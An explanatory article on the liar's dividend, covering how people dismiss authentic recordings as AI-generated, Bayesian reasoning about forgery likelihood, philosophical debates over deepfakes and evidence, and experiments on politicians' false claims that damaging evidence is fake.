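# Dismissing real evidence as AI-generated: the liar's dividend and motivated judgments of authenticity

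## What it means to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated

People sometimes dismiss an authentic photograph, video or sound recording as made by artificial intelligence (AI). For example, on 1 September 2025 a video circulated online showing a small black bag and a long white object dropping from an upstairs window of the White House. The next day President Donald Trump told reporters that the video had "got to be fake" because the windows are heavy and sealed shut (Newsday, 2025). Hours earlier, the White House had told several news outlets that the video showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*. Trump added: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

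Trump's remark was a *denial*, a claim by the person shown in a recording, or by an ally, that the recording is fake. (He does not appear in the video, but he was answering for his own house.) *Dismissal* is a viewer's own judgment that a real recording is fake, as when a member of the public watches the clip and decides that AI made it. *Authentic* media record a real event. *Synthetic* media are media that AI generated or substantially altered, and a *deepfake* is synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

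The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true, damaging evidence fake, which is easier to do because convincing fakes exist. Trump's denial of the video of a bag falling from a window is a weak example, because the video did him little damage and he had little to gain by denying it. His joke about blaming AI for something "really bad" describes the dividend better.

### Chesney and Citron's prediction

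The term "liar's dividend" comes from two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron. In July 2018 they posted online a draft of *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), which surveyed the harms they expected from deepfake technology. The draft contains both the term and the prediction, in nearly the same words as the final text that the California Law Review published in 2019.

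Most of the harms in the survey arise when people believe a fake. Chesney and Citron called the last one, the liar's dividend, different in kind because the lie is a denial that something real took place. They saw two ways for an accused person to use the technology. The accused can manufacture counter-evidence, such as an altered video that seems to contradict the accusation, though Chesney and Citron thought this risky because somebody may expose the forgery. The accused can also simply call the authentic recording a deepfake, which requires no forgery.

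Chesney and Citron argued that once people learn how convincingly software can fake video, they may doubt authentic recordings as readily as forged ones, because knowing that fakes exist does not tell them which videos are fake. A person accused on the basis of a genuine video can then appeal to a doubt the audience already has. They concluded that the liar's dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes.

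This last step is the surprising one, since it turns a standard remedy for deception into a cause of it. It is also the step most open to challenge. If education taught people to tell real recordings from fake ones, false denials would become less believable, so the prediction holds only if education spreads doubt faster than it spreads skill. In *Deep Fakes* the support for it is an imagined case, with no experiment behind it. (How far the mere possibility of forgery ought to lower a reasonable person's confidence in a recording is a separate question, about probability.)

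Chesney and Citron also wrote that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs, and that awareness of deepfakes may give them "a convenient excuse" for doing so. This second mechanism should make people suspicious of unwelcome recordings in particular, whereas widespread doubt should make them suspicious of every recording. An audience could show either pattern without the other.

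People were dismissing damaging reports as fake before AI. Chesney and Citron place the liar's dividend within a longer decline of trust in the news, in which "fake news" had already become "a useful substitute for argument when confronted with damaging factual assertions". They expected accusations of "fake news" to extend to "deep-fake news". A recording used to be a reporter's best reply to the older accusation, but the newer one targets the recording itself. Still, a politician who escapes blame by calling a recording a deepfake might have escaped just as well by calling the story "fake news". Crediting AI would require evidence that the denial worked better than it would have if convincing fakes did not exist.

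### Who makes the claim, and whether it is true

Experts often differ in whether they worry about people who deny real evidence or viewers who doubt it. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports one expert's view on each concern, both informed opinions rather than measurements. Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, says that being duped by synthetic media is not the main harm; he worries more that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

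The denier usually knows whether the event happened and the viewer usually does not, so a false denial is normally a lie, while a false dismissal may be an honest mistake. Demonstrating a liar's dividend requires showing that the denial left the denier better off than some alternative, such as silence or an apology. Demonstrating dismissal only requires showing that viewers call an authentic recording fake, whether or not anyone prompted them.

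The distinction between an accused person and a hostile viewer is not always clear. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) mentions a politician who publicly claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. The politician resembles a hostile viewer with a very large audience more than an accused person, because they were not escaping blame for anything in the picture.

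A claim that a recording is fake may be true, whoever makes it. Chesney and Citron opened their article with such a case. In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered a still image so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution, and the altered picture went viral. Disbelieving every claim of fakery would have hurt her, as it would hurt any victim of a deepfake.

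Fact-checkers could settle the González case quickly because the original image was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the forgeries were poor. Many recordings are harder to check. If a single anonymous source leaks an audio clip, and there is no original file, second recording or willing witness, the claim that AI made it may never be settled. A record of the file's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and how it was changed, would sometimes settle it, and content credentials are an attempt to attach such a record to the file. An unresolved claim does not belong in a count of liar's dividends, even if the denial looks convenient, because the term applies only when the evidence is real.

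### Motives and errors

An *authenticity judgment* is a person's decision about whether an item is authentic or synthetic. Researchers who study the politics of these judgments call content *congruent* if it fits the viewer's political side or beliefs, and *incongruent* if it conflicts with them. A video of a senator taking a bribe is incongruent for the senator's supporters and congruent for the opposition.

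A supporter who watches that video may call it AI because she does not want it to be true. This is *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. But she may instead reason that a fake is more likely because the senator has a clean record of twenty years and fakes are common. She is then updating from honest prior beliefs, and may be wrong without being biased. She reaches the same verdict either way, so her motive cannot be inferred from the verdict alone. Chesney and Citron conflated the two, citing both research that people believe what accords with their existing beliefs and research that people accept information that pleases them. Only the second tendency is motivated reasoning in the strict sense.

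People can also dismiss real evidence simply by mistake. An authenticity judgment has four possible outcomes, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a percentage for each. In the experiment, 136 people each viewed 20 images of the kind that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were authentic photographs and half were synthetic. The percentages exclude the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure".

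| | Judged real | Judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | Correct acceptance: 64.2% | Dismissal: 35.8% |
| **Synthetic** | Viewer fooled: 34.6% | Correct detection: 65.4% |

Participants dismissed authentic photographs as AI-generated in more than a third of their judgments, although they had no stake in a stranger's dented car. For receipts, the share was 51.3%. A high rate of dismissal is therefore not evidence of motivated reasoning by itself. It also doesn't show how often people dismiss real images on social media, because Tan and colleagues told participants that some of the images might be AI-generated, and people scrolling through a feed are not usually looking for fakes.

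*Discernment* is how well a person tells authentic items from synthetic ones. A simple measure is the percentage of synthetic items people call AI minus the percentage of authentic items they call AI. In the table, that is 65.4 minus 35.8, or about 30 percentage points. Someone who called everything AI would identify every synthetic item but still score zero. *Response bias* is a general tendency to give one answer, whatever the item. Tan and colleagues' participants had almost none, since they answered "AI" about half the time and half the images were synthetic.

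Two groups of people can be about equally good at telling real items from synthetic ones and still differ in how often they dismiss real ones. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on silent five-second clips of a single person speaking in public. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the authentic ones, and misjudged the other 24.0% of the authentic clips. Their discernment on the simple measure is about 29 points, nearly the same as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but they leaned towards "real" and dismissed far fewer authentic items. The materials differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures show why it is hard to infer much about dismissal from a single accuracy score.

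An *AI attribution bias* is a tendency to call items AI-generated more often than they are. Kamali and colleagues may have observed one on a public website where people tested their ability to spot AI images. Visitors called 63% of the images fake at first, but the tendency weakened after a few images. However, for part of the experiment, the site did not keep an even split of real and synthetic images, so the 63% can't simply be compared with 50%. The visitors had also come to the site to look for fakes.

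General suspicion is a tendency to judge everything as AI-generated, while selective suspicion means dismissing items that conflict with one's views more often than items that fit them. An average across people can hide either. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, found almost no average tendency towards either answer among 973 US adults who judged everyday video clips, but individuals varied a good deal, some leaning towards "AI" and others towards "human-made".

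Experiments in this field often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 18 videos, the average accuracy was 62%, and the standard deviation was 14 percentage points. A lesson that raised average accuracy by 7 points would have an effect of half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the lesson would outscore about 69% of those who did not. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be 1.4 points, or about one extra correct answer for every four people.

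### How well people can now tell

On average, people do somewhat better than chance at spotting AI-generated images, but no better than chance against the best generators. Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, put US adults' detection rate at about 71% for images from early versions of Midjourney and 54% for models released since 2025. Tan and colleagues' participants caught 93.0% of images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Results for video are similar. Xue and colleagues, who used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, found an overall accuracy of 62.5%. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly labelled generated videos in 60.3% of judgments and called authentic footage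 generated in 22.8%. Two studies found higher scores, but both used older generators. Kamali and colleagues' visitors correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs in a 2024 experiment that used generators such as Midjourney V5 and V6 and Stable Diffusion. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reported human scores of about 85% on both real portraits and synthetic ones from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

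A viewer's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether their verdict is right. Among Tan and colleagues' participants, accuracy rose from about 30% at the second-lowest level of confidence to 82% when they said they were completely certain.

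## How the possibility of forgery weakens a real recording

A viewer who cannot tell by looking whether a recording is authentic can still consider how likely it is to be forged. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much that probability matters. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it did not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1/99.

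Suppose a video appears to show a senator taking a bribe. Let *r* be the chance that such a video would surface if the senator took the bribe, and let *f* be the chance that a forged one would surface if the senator did not. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × *r*/*f*

The prior odds are the viewer's odds on the bribe before the video appeared, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards. If *r* and *f* are equal, the video is as likely to appear whether or not the bribe happened, and it should change nobody's mind. (Somebody could also forge a video of a bribe that really took place, but that is rare enough to ignore here.)

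### A worked example

In this example, *r* is 0.5, meaning that half of all such bribes would produce a video. When a convincing forgery required a film studio, *f* might have been 0.001, which makes *r*/*f* 500. If cheap software raises *f* to 0.05, the ratio falls to 10. These values are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The table shows the probability that each of three viewers should assign to the bribe having happened.

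| Viewer | Before the video | After it, if *f* = 0.001 | After it, if *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the senator | 1% | 83% | 9% |
| Undecided | 50% | 99.8% | 91% |
| Opponent of the senator | 90% | 99.98% | 98.9% |

The video is authentic in every case. When forgery becomes easy, the undecided viewer loses some confidence in the video and the opponent loses hardly any, but the supporter goes from believing it to dismissing it. The supporter and the opponent agree about how often bribes produce videos and how often people forge them, and neither makes a mistake. Yet they end up about 90 percentage points apart, compared with about 16 under the older technology. A partisan gap in who believes a recording therefore does not prove motivated reasoning, since honest people with different prior beliefs would show one too.

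*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same formula to scientific results that look convincing. It argues that the value of such evidence depends almost entirely on the chance of a convincing result when the claim is false, because genuine results nearly always look convincing. For secret acts, *r*, the chance that a real act produces a recording, matters as well. If only one bribe in a hundred ends up on video, *r* is 0.01, and even the old *f* of 0.001 gives a ratio of just 10. Recordings of well-hidden wrongdoing were therefore easier to doubt than recordings of public events long before AI.

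Kamitani and Shirakawa also use a standard theorem of information theory to point out that processing a record cannot add information about what it records. A sharpened copy of the bribe video is no better as evidence than the original. High quality can even make viewers suspicious. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, gives the example of the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez's recording of the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The sound is poor, as expected from a hidden microphone, which makes the recording more believable. But forgers can imitate poor sound too, and once they do so routinely, it stops being a sign of authenticity.

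### What the chance of a forgery depends on

The chance that somebody would forge this particular recording and circulate it is *f*, which depends on motive as well as software and is different from the share of online videos that are fake. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) imagines an audio recording, released late in the 2020 US presidential campaign, in which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. Rini disliked Trump and thought there were strong reasons to suspect him, but wrote that she would still seriously doubt the recording. Many people at home and abroad would have wanted to forge one, whether or not the collusion was real.

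Inspecting the video helps only modestly. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people were about 1.9 times as likely to judge an authentic image real as they were to judge a synthetic one real. At that accuracy, a verdict of "real" would multiply the odds that the video is real by 1.9, raising the estimate of the supporter in the table from 9% to 16%. If training enabled people to accept 90% of authentic items and only 10% of synthetic ones, the multiplier would be 9 and her estimate would reach 48%. A lesson that only taught her that deepfakes are common would raise her estimate of *f* and make her doubt the video more.

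Viewers can only guess at *f*, which leaves room for a vague argument that *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) calls synthetic doubt, a challenge to digital evidence based on the possibility that AI made or altered it. The paper discusses international criminal trials, where a military commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the audio. That possibility alone shows only that *f* is above zero, which was already true with film. To weaken the video much, the commander would have to give some reason to think that *f* is large compared with *r*, such as a known forger with access to recordings of his voice.

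### What a denial adds

Suppose the senator says that the bribe video is a deepfake. This denial is a second piece of evidence. It multiplies the odds by the chance that a guilty senator would deny the video, divided by the chance that an innocent one would. An innocent senator would presumably always deny it. If guilty senators would do so 90% of the time, the multiplier is 0.9. The undecided viewer drops from 91% to 90%, and the supporter from about 9% to 8%. The denial should barely change anyone's mind, because guilty senators would make it almost as often as innocent ones.

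Silence could hurt the senator much more. Suppose 1% of innocent senators would say nothing, compared with 10% of guilty ones. Silence would then multiply the odds of guilt by 10 and raise the undecided viewer's estimate from 91% to 99%. A guilty senator may therefore do better by denying the video than by staying silent, even if the denial gives nobody a reason to think the video is fake. In an experiment that compares denial with silence, part of the apparent benefit of denial may come from the harm that silence does.

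A denial should count for more when lying carries a penalty. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender faces no extra penalty for lying. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts cheap talk with a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which the amount of deception depends on the size of the penalty. The paper then adds a detector that gives imperfect evidence of lies. If fear of exposure stopped most guilty senators from denying, so that only 20% did, a denial would lower the undecided viewer's estimate from 91% to 67%. A denial that reporters can check has a similar effect, because few guilty senators could prove, for example, that they were abroad on the day of the bribe.

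A false denial therefore works best while few people use it. As more guilty politicians call recordings deepfakes, the multiplier approaches 1 and the claim becomes less persuasive.

A denial can also change what the viewer believes about forgery. Someone who has never thought about deepfakes may start with *f* at 0.001 and be 99.8% sure of the bribe. If the denial reminds her that such videos are now easy to make, and she raises *f* to 0.05, her confidence falls to 90%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the new value of *f*, which a news report about deepfakes could have changed just as well. *Informational uncertainty*, a denial strategy in which the accused claims that nobody can know what is true any more, can be understood this way. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno distinguish it from *oppositional rallying*, in which the accused blames opponents for the supposed fake and calls on supporters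 to stand firm. Blaming opponents may raise *f* by suggesting a motive for forgery, but it may also win support without changing anybody's view of the video.

The reminder should have little effect on viewers who already know about deepfakes, because they found the video less convincing even before the senator said anything. The senator still benefits from their awareness, but an experiment that only compares a denial with no denial among such viewers would miss that benefit. So Chesney and Citron's prediction could be correct even if denials themselves had almost no measurable effect.

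Repeating a denial may not settle whether it is true. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models an audience that is unsure both of the facts and of whether the speaker is honest. A dishonest speaker sends the messages that an honest one would plausibly send if the facts were different. For example, a guilty senator talks exactly as a framed one would. Even after an unlimited number of messages, some members of the audience still disagree about the facts, although all of them reason correctly.

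Denials can also benefit the people who make them without changing anyone's beliefs. In court, they may delay the proceedings and force costly disputes between experts, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*. The formula leaves out these benefits because it covers only what people should believe.

### Fallis on how much information videos carry

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos will carry less information than they once did if deepfakes become cheap and easy to make. Nobody can witness everything in person, and in *Seeing is not believing* Fallis calls videos "the next best thing" in many cases. People trust them partly because faking them used to be slow and expensive.

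Fallis takes his idea of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who developed it partly to explain signals between animals. A bird's alarm call carries a lot of information if birds rarely give it without a hawk nearby, and less if false alarms are common. Likewise, as Sorell explains the argument, deepfakes of Barack Obama make it less probable that he is speaking when a video seems to show him speaking. This lowers *r*/*f* in the formula. Kamitani and Shirakawa measure evidence by the logarithm of that ratio, and on their scale the evidence from the bribe video falls from 2.7 to 1.

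Fallis argues that deepfakes can harm viewers by giving them false beliefs, or by leading them to stop forming beliefs at all because they no longer know which videos to trust. The second harm can occur even if deepfakes fool hardly anyone. Sorell cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), who showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake in which Obama insults Donald Trump. About 15% of those who saw a four-second clip believed that Obama had said it, while over 35% answered that they did not know. But the clip was synthetic, so these viewers were right to be uncertain, and the result doesn't show that they would have been equally unsure of an authentic one.

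Some philosophers set a stricter standard, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this standard to a viewer who watches only authentic videos but could easily have come across one sophisticated deepfake. Her beliefs are true, but she has been lucky, like a driver who stops at the one real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts. On this view, a single deepfake that she could easily have seen can keep her from knowing what the authentic videos show, though by the odds formula she may still have good reason to be 91% sure.

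### Rini on recordings as a check on testimony

Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, is more concerned with testimony, which is what people learn by taking one another's word. People usually have reason to trust it because a speaker caught lying or talking nonsense loses her reputation. Rini argues that recordings help to hold speakers accountable in this way, and calls them an "epistemic backstop".

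Recordings do this in two ways. Sometimes they correct testimony directly, which Rini calls acute correction. President Richard Nixon had denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up when, in 1974, he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his closest defenders abandoned him, and he resigned within weeks. Those defenders were like the supporter in the worked example, for whom the strength of a recording makes the most difference.

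In passive regulation, which Rini thinks is more important, people speak more carefully about public events because somebody may have recorded them, even if no one ever plays a tape. After Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, but many observers concluded that Comey had probably been telling the truth, since he must have known that a president might record him.

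The possibility of a recording thus deters lying, a deterrent that cheap talk lacks. If liars can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, this deterrent weakens, and testimony becomes less trustworthy even when no recording is involved. Rini expects the decline to come through "backstop crises", in which a recording seems to settle a dispute and the accused replies that it is a deepfake. The public argues for days and probably splits by party. Whoever is right, everyone learns that a recording may not settle a dispute and starts to wonder whether to trust the next one.

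Rini writes that deepfakes may demote recordings to the status of paintings. A painting is like testimony because its accuracy depends on the painter's skill and honesty, whereas a photograph is closer to seeing the thing itself. She once saw an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place, and a photograph showed that the painter had changed the view. A recording that is only as trustworthy as its maker cannot easily settle a dispute between witnesses.

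One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be faked, and testimony has survived. Rini replies that recordings are more gripping than still pictures, that machine learning can produce forgeries in bulk, and that video has so far served as the check on doubtful photographs. She also points to how quickly a forger can answer a challenge. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign objected that no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have forged them so quickly.

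Under the formula, two independent recordings that each have a ratio of 10 together multiply the odds by 100, which would raise the supporter in the example from 1% to 50%. If a forger can produce a second angle as easily as a real second camera could record one, the extra video adds nothing and she stays at 9%. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about scientific results, which do not add up as evidence if they share a source of error.

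Rini admits that her claims about the consequences are speculative. Nixon's case shows that recordings can correct testimony, but it does not show how much of people's everyday honesty depends on the chance of being recorded.

### Objections from Sorell and Habgood-Coote

Sorell denies that deepfakes weaken videos in general as evidence, and objects that Fallis treats all deepfakes alike when many do no harm. An educational film with a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt might show him doing things he really did. Other deepfakes never reach a given viewer, or show people she has no interest in, such as a minor actor in a Moldovan television series. In the formula, *f* concerns forgeries of one particular event, so deepfakes of other people need not change it, however many there are.

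This objection works against arguments that rely only on the total number of deepfakes. It is weaker for videos of famous politicians, who Sorell accepts are more exposed, since they have enemies and large audiences. Viewers also have to estimate *f* for themselves. Someone who has heard that the internet is full of deepfakes may therefore distrust a video more than she should, even if nobody had any reason to forge it.

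Sorell argues, against Rini, that recordings check disputed testimony rather than testimony in general. In his example, Adam leaves a voicemail claiming to be at work when he is in a bar. Being recorded does little to keep him honest if the listener is a casual acquaintance who will never look into it. If the police stop Adam as he drives away, and a camera has filmed him walking drunk to his car, he has more reason to tell the truth, but mainly because of what the police can do to him. This makes the backstop narrower than Rini claims. But the objection has little bearing on the liar's dividend, because a politician who calls damaging evidence fake is already in a dispute.

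Sorell also doubts that Nixon's fall is a useful guide to the present. In 1974 most Americans followed a few news sources that broadly agreed on the facts, so a single tape could change many minds at once. A backstop crisis would need the same shared attention, but today's audience is split among partisan outlets and social media. He adds that many Trump supporters and some senior politicians denied or explained away the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, even though people had watched it on live television, which he considers better evidence than a recording. He questions what further harm deepfakes could do if people won't believe live television.

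Easy forgery could still affect people who would otherwise have changed their minds. The supporter in the worked example distrusts the accusation at first, and only strong evidence persuades her. The Capitol attack also involved a different kind of disbelief. One common false story was that left-wing extremists had carried it out, and people who believed it accepted that the pictures were authentic but disputed who was in them. Sorell's example shows that partisans can resist evidence without AI, but it doesn't show that easy forgery has no effect on more open-minded viewers.

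Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that people trust recordings because they rely on a social practice of making, editing and publishing them, in which faking breaks the rules and others punish it. He questions whether the camera itself was ever the source of that trust. Deepfakes break the rules of this practice, as do misleading edits and false captions. He concludes that deepfakes reduce the reliability of recordings by degrees. This fits Fallis's argument better than that of Rini, who expects recordings to become a different kind of evidence.

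Habgood-Coote finds several precedents in the history of photography. William Mumler sold pictures that claimed to show the spirits of the dead, which he made by exposing a negative more than once. After his trial in 1869, a writer in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors and pasted the heads of real Communards onto their bodies to fake scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. Newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote says this changed when journalists came to regard truthfulness as part of their profession and "faker" became an insult.

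Professional rules lower *f* in the formula for recordings from certain sources, whatever the software can do. A news agency that dismisses photographers for faking gives viewers a reason to trust its pictures. The rules do much less for anonymous leaks, which have no known maker to punish, and many of the recordings that embarrass politicians are anonymous leaks. Habgood-Coote also wrote that most deepfakes were visibly crude and that good ones took considerable skill to make. That fairly described the 2022 videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky that he discussed, but viewers now detect only about half of the images from the best generators. His argument about social rules still stands because it does not depend on forgeries being crude.

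### Telling reasonable doubt from selective doubt

Doubting an unwelcome recording is reasonable if the viewer would doubt a welcome one just as much on the same evidence. The right comparison is how much each recording changes her odds, because her final belief also depends on what she believed before. After watching a video of a senator taking a bribe, a supporter who goes from 1% to 9% sure that it happened and an opponent who goes from 90% to 98.9% have both multiplied their odds by about 10. If the supporter multiplies her odds by 500 after seeing a similar video, from a similar source, of a rival senator taking a bribe, she is applying two standards.

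She might argue that forgers target her party more often. If they do, a higher *f* for videos of her own senator would be correct, but she would need evidence for it other than her dislike of the video. She can also make the mistake of counting her trust in the senator twice. Her prior odds already include that trust, so she counts it again if she raises *f* because she thinks the senator would never take a bribe.

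*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) models this kind of bias formally. Voters receive a signal about the climate that may be genuine or fake, and their wishes influence how likely they think it is to be fake. For example, a voter can set that probability to zero and treat the signal as certainly genuine. A viewer who calls an unwelcome video AI-generated would likewise be biased in estimating how likely it is to be fake.

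Rini applied a single standard to the imagined recording of Trump. It would have confirmed her suspicions, but she doubted it for a reason that applies to any politician with powerful enemies.

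## Experiments on politicians who falsely claim that evidence is fake

Researchers have tested whether a false denial helps a politician by showing people a real scandal, randomly varying how the politician appears to respond, and comparing the groups' opinions of the politician. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) published the first experiments of this kind in *The Liar's Dividend*, running five between February 2021 and November 2022 with a total of 15,287 American adults. False denials won politicians some support when people had read about the scandal, but rarely when they had watched it on video. A much smaller German experiment from early 2024 found a large benefit from falsely denying a video, but it compared the denial with an apology.

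### The scandals and the invented replies

Each participant learned about real remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans (Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, according to *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*). The remarks were largely about race, ethnicity or gender, and people might find them insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, with the news channel's banner cropped out, and others read a text that the researchers had made from its transcript.

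The denials were fictional, but Schiff and colleagues modelled them on statements by real politicians. Williamson summarizes the wording in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In the informational uncertainty version, the politician argued that misinformation was now so common that "you can't know what's true". In the oppositional rallying version, he complained that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and added that his supporters knew who was on their side. The researchers avoided the phrase "fake news", which a pilot study had shown to be polarizing, and had the politician call the story "false and misleading" instead. Participants who had watched the video read a denial that called it a deepfake.

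Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers averaged the four answers into one support score. They also asked whether participants believed the story and whether they trusted the media. At the end, the researchers told everyone which parts were made up.

Schiff and colleagues varied the form of the scandal and the replies from one study to the next:

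| Study | Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, informational uncertainty, oppositional rallying |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, informational uncertainty, oppositional rallying |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Informational uncertainty, plain denial, apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, informational uncertainty, oppositional rallying |
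| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, informational uncertainty, oppositional rallying |

Study 4 repeated Study 1 exactly, but on a survey platform with more attentive participants, 96% of whom answered both attention checks correctly, compared with 37% to 44% in the other studies. Inattention probably did not cause the results, because the effects were about the same or stronger among people who passed the checks.

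### Denials of written reports

Among people who had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial won politicians more support than silence did. Combining Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5, Schiff and colleagues found that informational uncertainty raised the support score by 0.17 standard deviations and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21. With a gain of 0.21, the average person who read the denial would be more supportive than about 58% of those who read no reply. In Study 1, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% after a denial. In Study 4, the figures were 58% after silence and about 49% after a denial.

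Every participant learned about the scandal, so the experiments do not show how popular the politicians would have been without it. The denials reduced the damage, but the fraction is unknown. Some of their apparent benefit may also arise because staying silent hurts politicians.

Both strategies worked fairly broadly, although the researchers had expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and informational uncertainty mainly on independents. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among those of the other party. Informational uncertainty was no more effective with independents than with the politician's own party, and seemed weakest with the other party. The researchers called the effect on political opponents surprising in a Brookings article for a general audience, *Watch out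 for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

But a similar gain on the scale can matter more in one party than in another. Charts in the *Supporting Material* show how many participants said they would support the politician. In Study 4, 23% of participants from his own party said they would when he stayed silent, 40% after he claimed informational uncertainty, and 36% after he blamed his opponents. Among participants from the other party, the figures were 3%, 6% and 4%. Most of the change in that group was from strong disagreement to milder disagreement or neutrality, which wouldn't win him many votes.

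Chesney and Citron expected people to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome evidence. If that were the main reason denials work, denials should have little effect on people who are happy to see the politician in trouble. The gains among opponents suggest that denials also work for a less partisan reason, which may be that people give some weight to what an accused person says.

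### Whether people believed the denial

A denial could win support by making people doubt that the politician made the remark. But in Studies 1, 2 and 4, Schiff and colleagues found that denials raised support without significantly affecting belief in the scandal. This may be because the question was unclear. It asked whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which someone who had just read his denial might have taken to mean his side of the story. The *Supporting Material* contains a sign of confusion from Study 2. Among people who read the informational uncertainty reply, those who believed the politician's claim were no less likely than the others to say they believed the scandal.

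For Study 5 the researchers wrote a clearer question, which quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. This time 44% of participants believed the politician had said it when the politician stayed silent, compared with 36% after a claim of informational uncertainty and 35% after oppositional rallying. The researchers had planned to analyse how each person's belief changed during the survey, but decided that the new question on its own was a better measure. The planned analysis gave a similar result.

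Study 5 therefore supports the idea that denials work partly by creating doubt, at least for written reports, since no participants watched a video. It doesn't show how much of the extra support came from doubt. People who believed the denial also tended to support the politician more, but they may have believed it because they liked him. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a denial might also impress people, whether or not they believe the politician, by showing that he is willing to fight the media.

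The denials did not significantly lower general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants said they trusted the media when the politician stayed silent. A single denial in a survey is also a weak test of whether years of such claims would reduce trust. The surveys did not ask about trust in recordings, which is the subject of Rini's worry about "backstop crises".

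### Claiming misinformation, denying plainly and apologizing

A denial that mentions deepfakes or "fake news" may work better than silence simply because it is a denial. Study 3 comes closer to testing what the claim of misinformation adds. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave participants a written account of a scandal followed by one of three replies from the politician: a claim of informational uncertainty, a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation, or an apology whose wording was based on a real one by Murtha.

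The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology (*p* = 0.012). The plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology (*p* = 0.252).

The researchers found no clear difference when they directly compared claiming misinformation with plain denial, so the results don't show that only the first works. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (*p* = 0.167), which implies a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, from about −0.03 to 0.15. Mentioning misinformation may add nothing to a plain denial, or it may add nearly as much as the whole gain over silence in the other studies.

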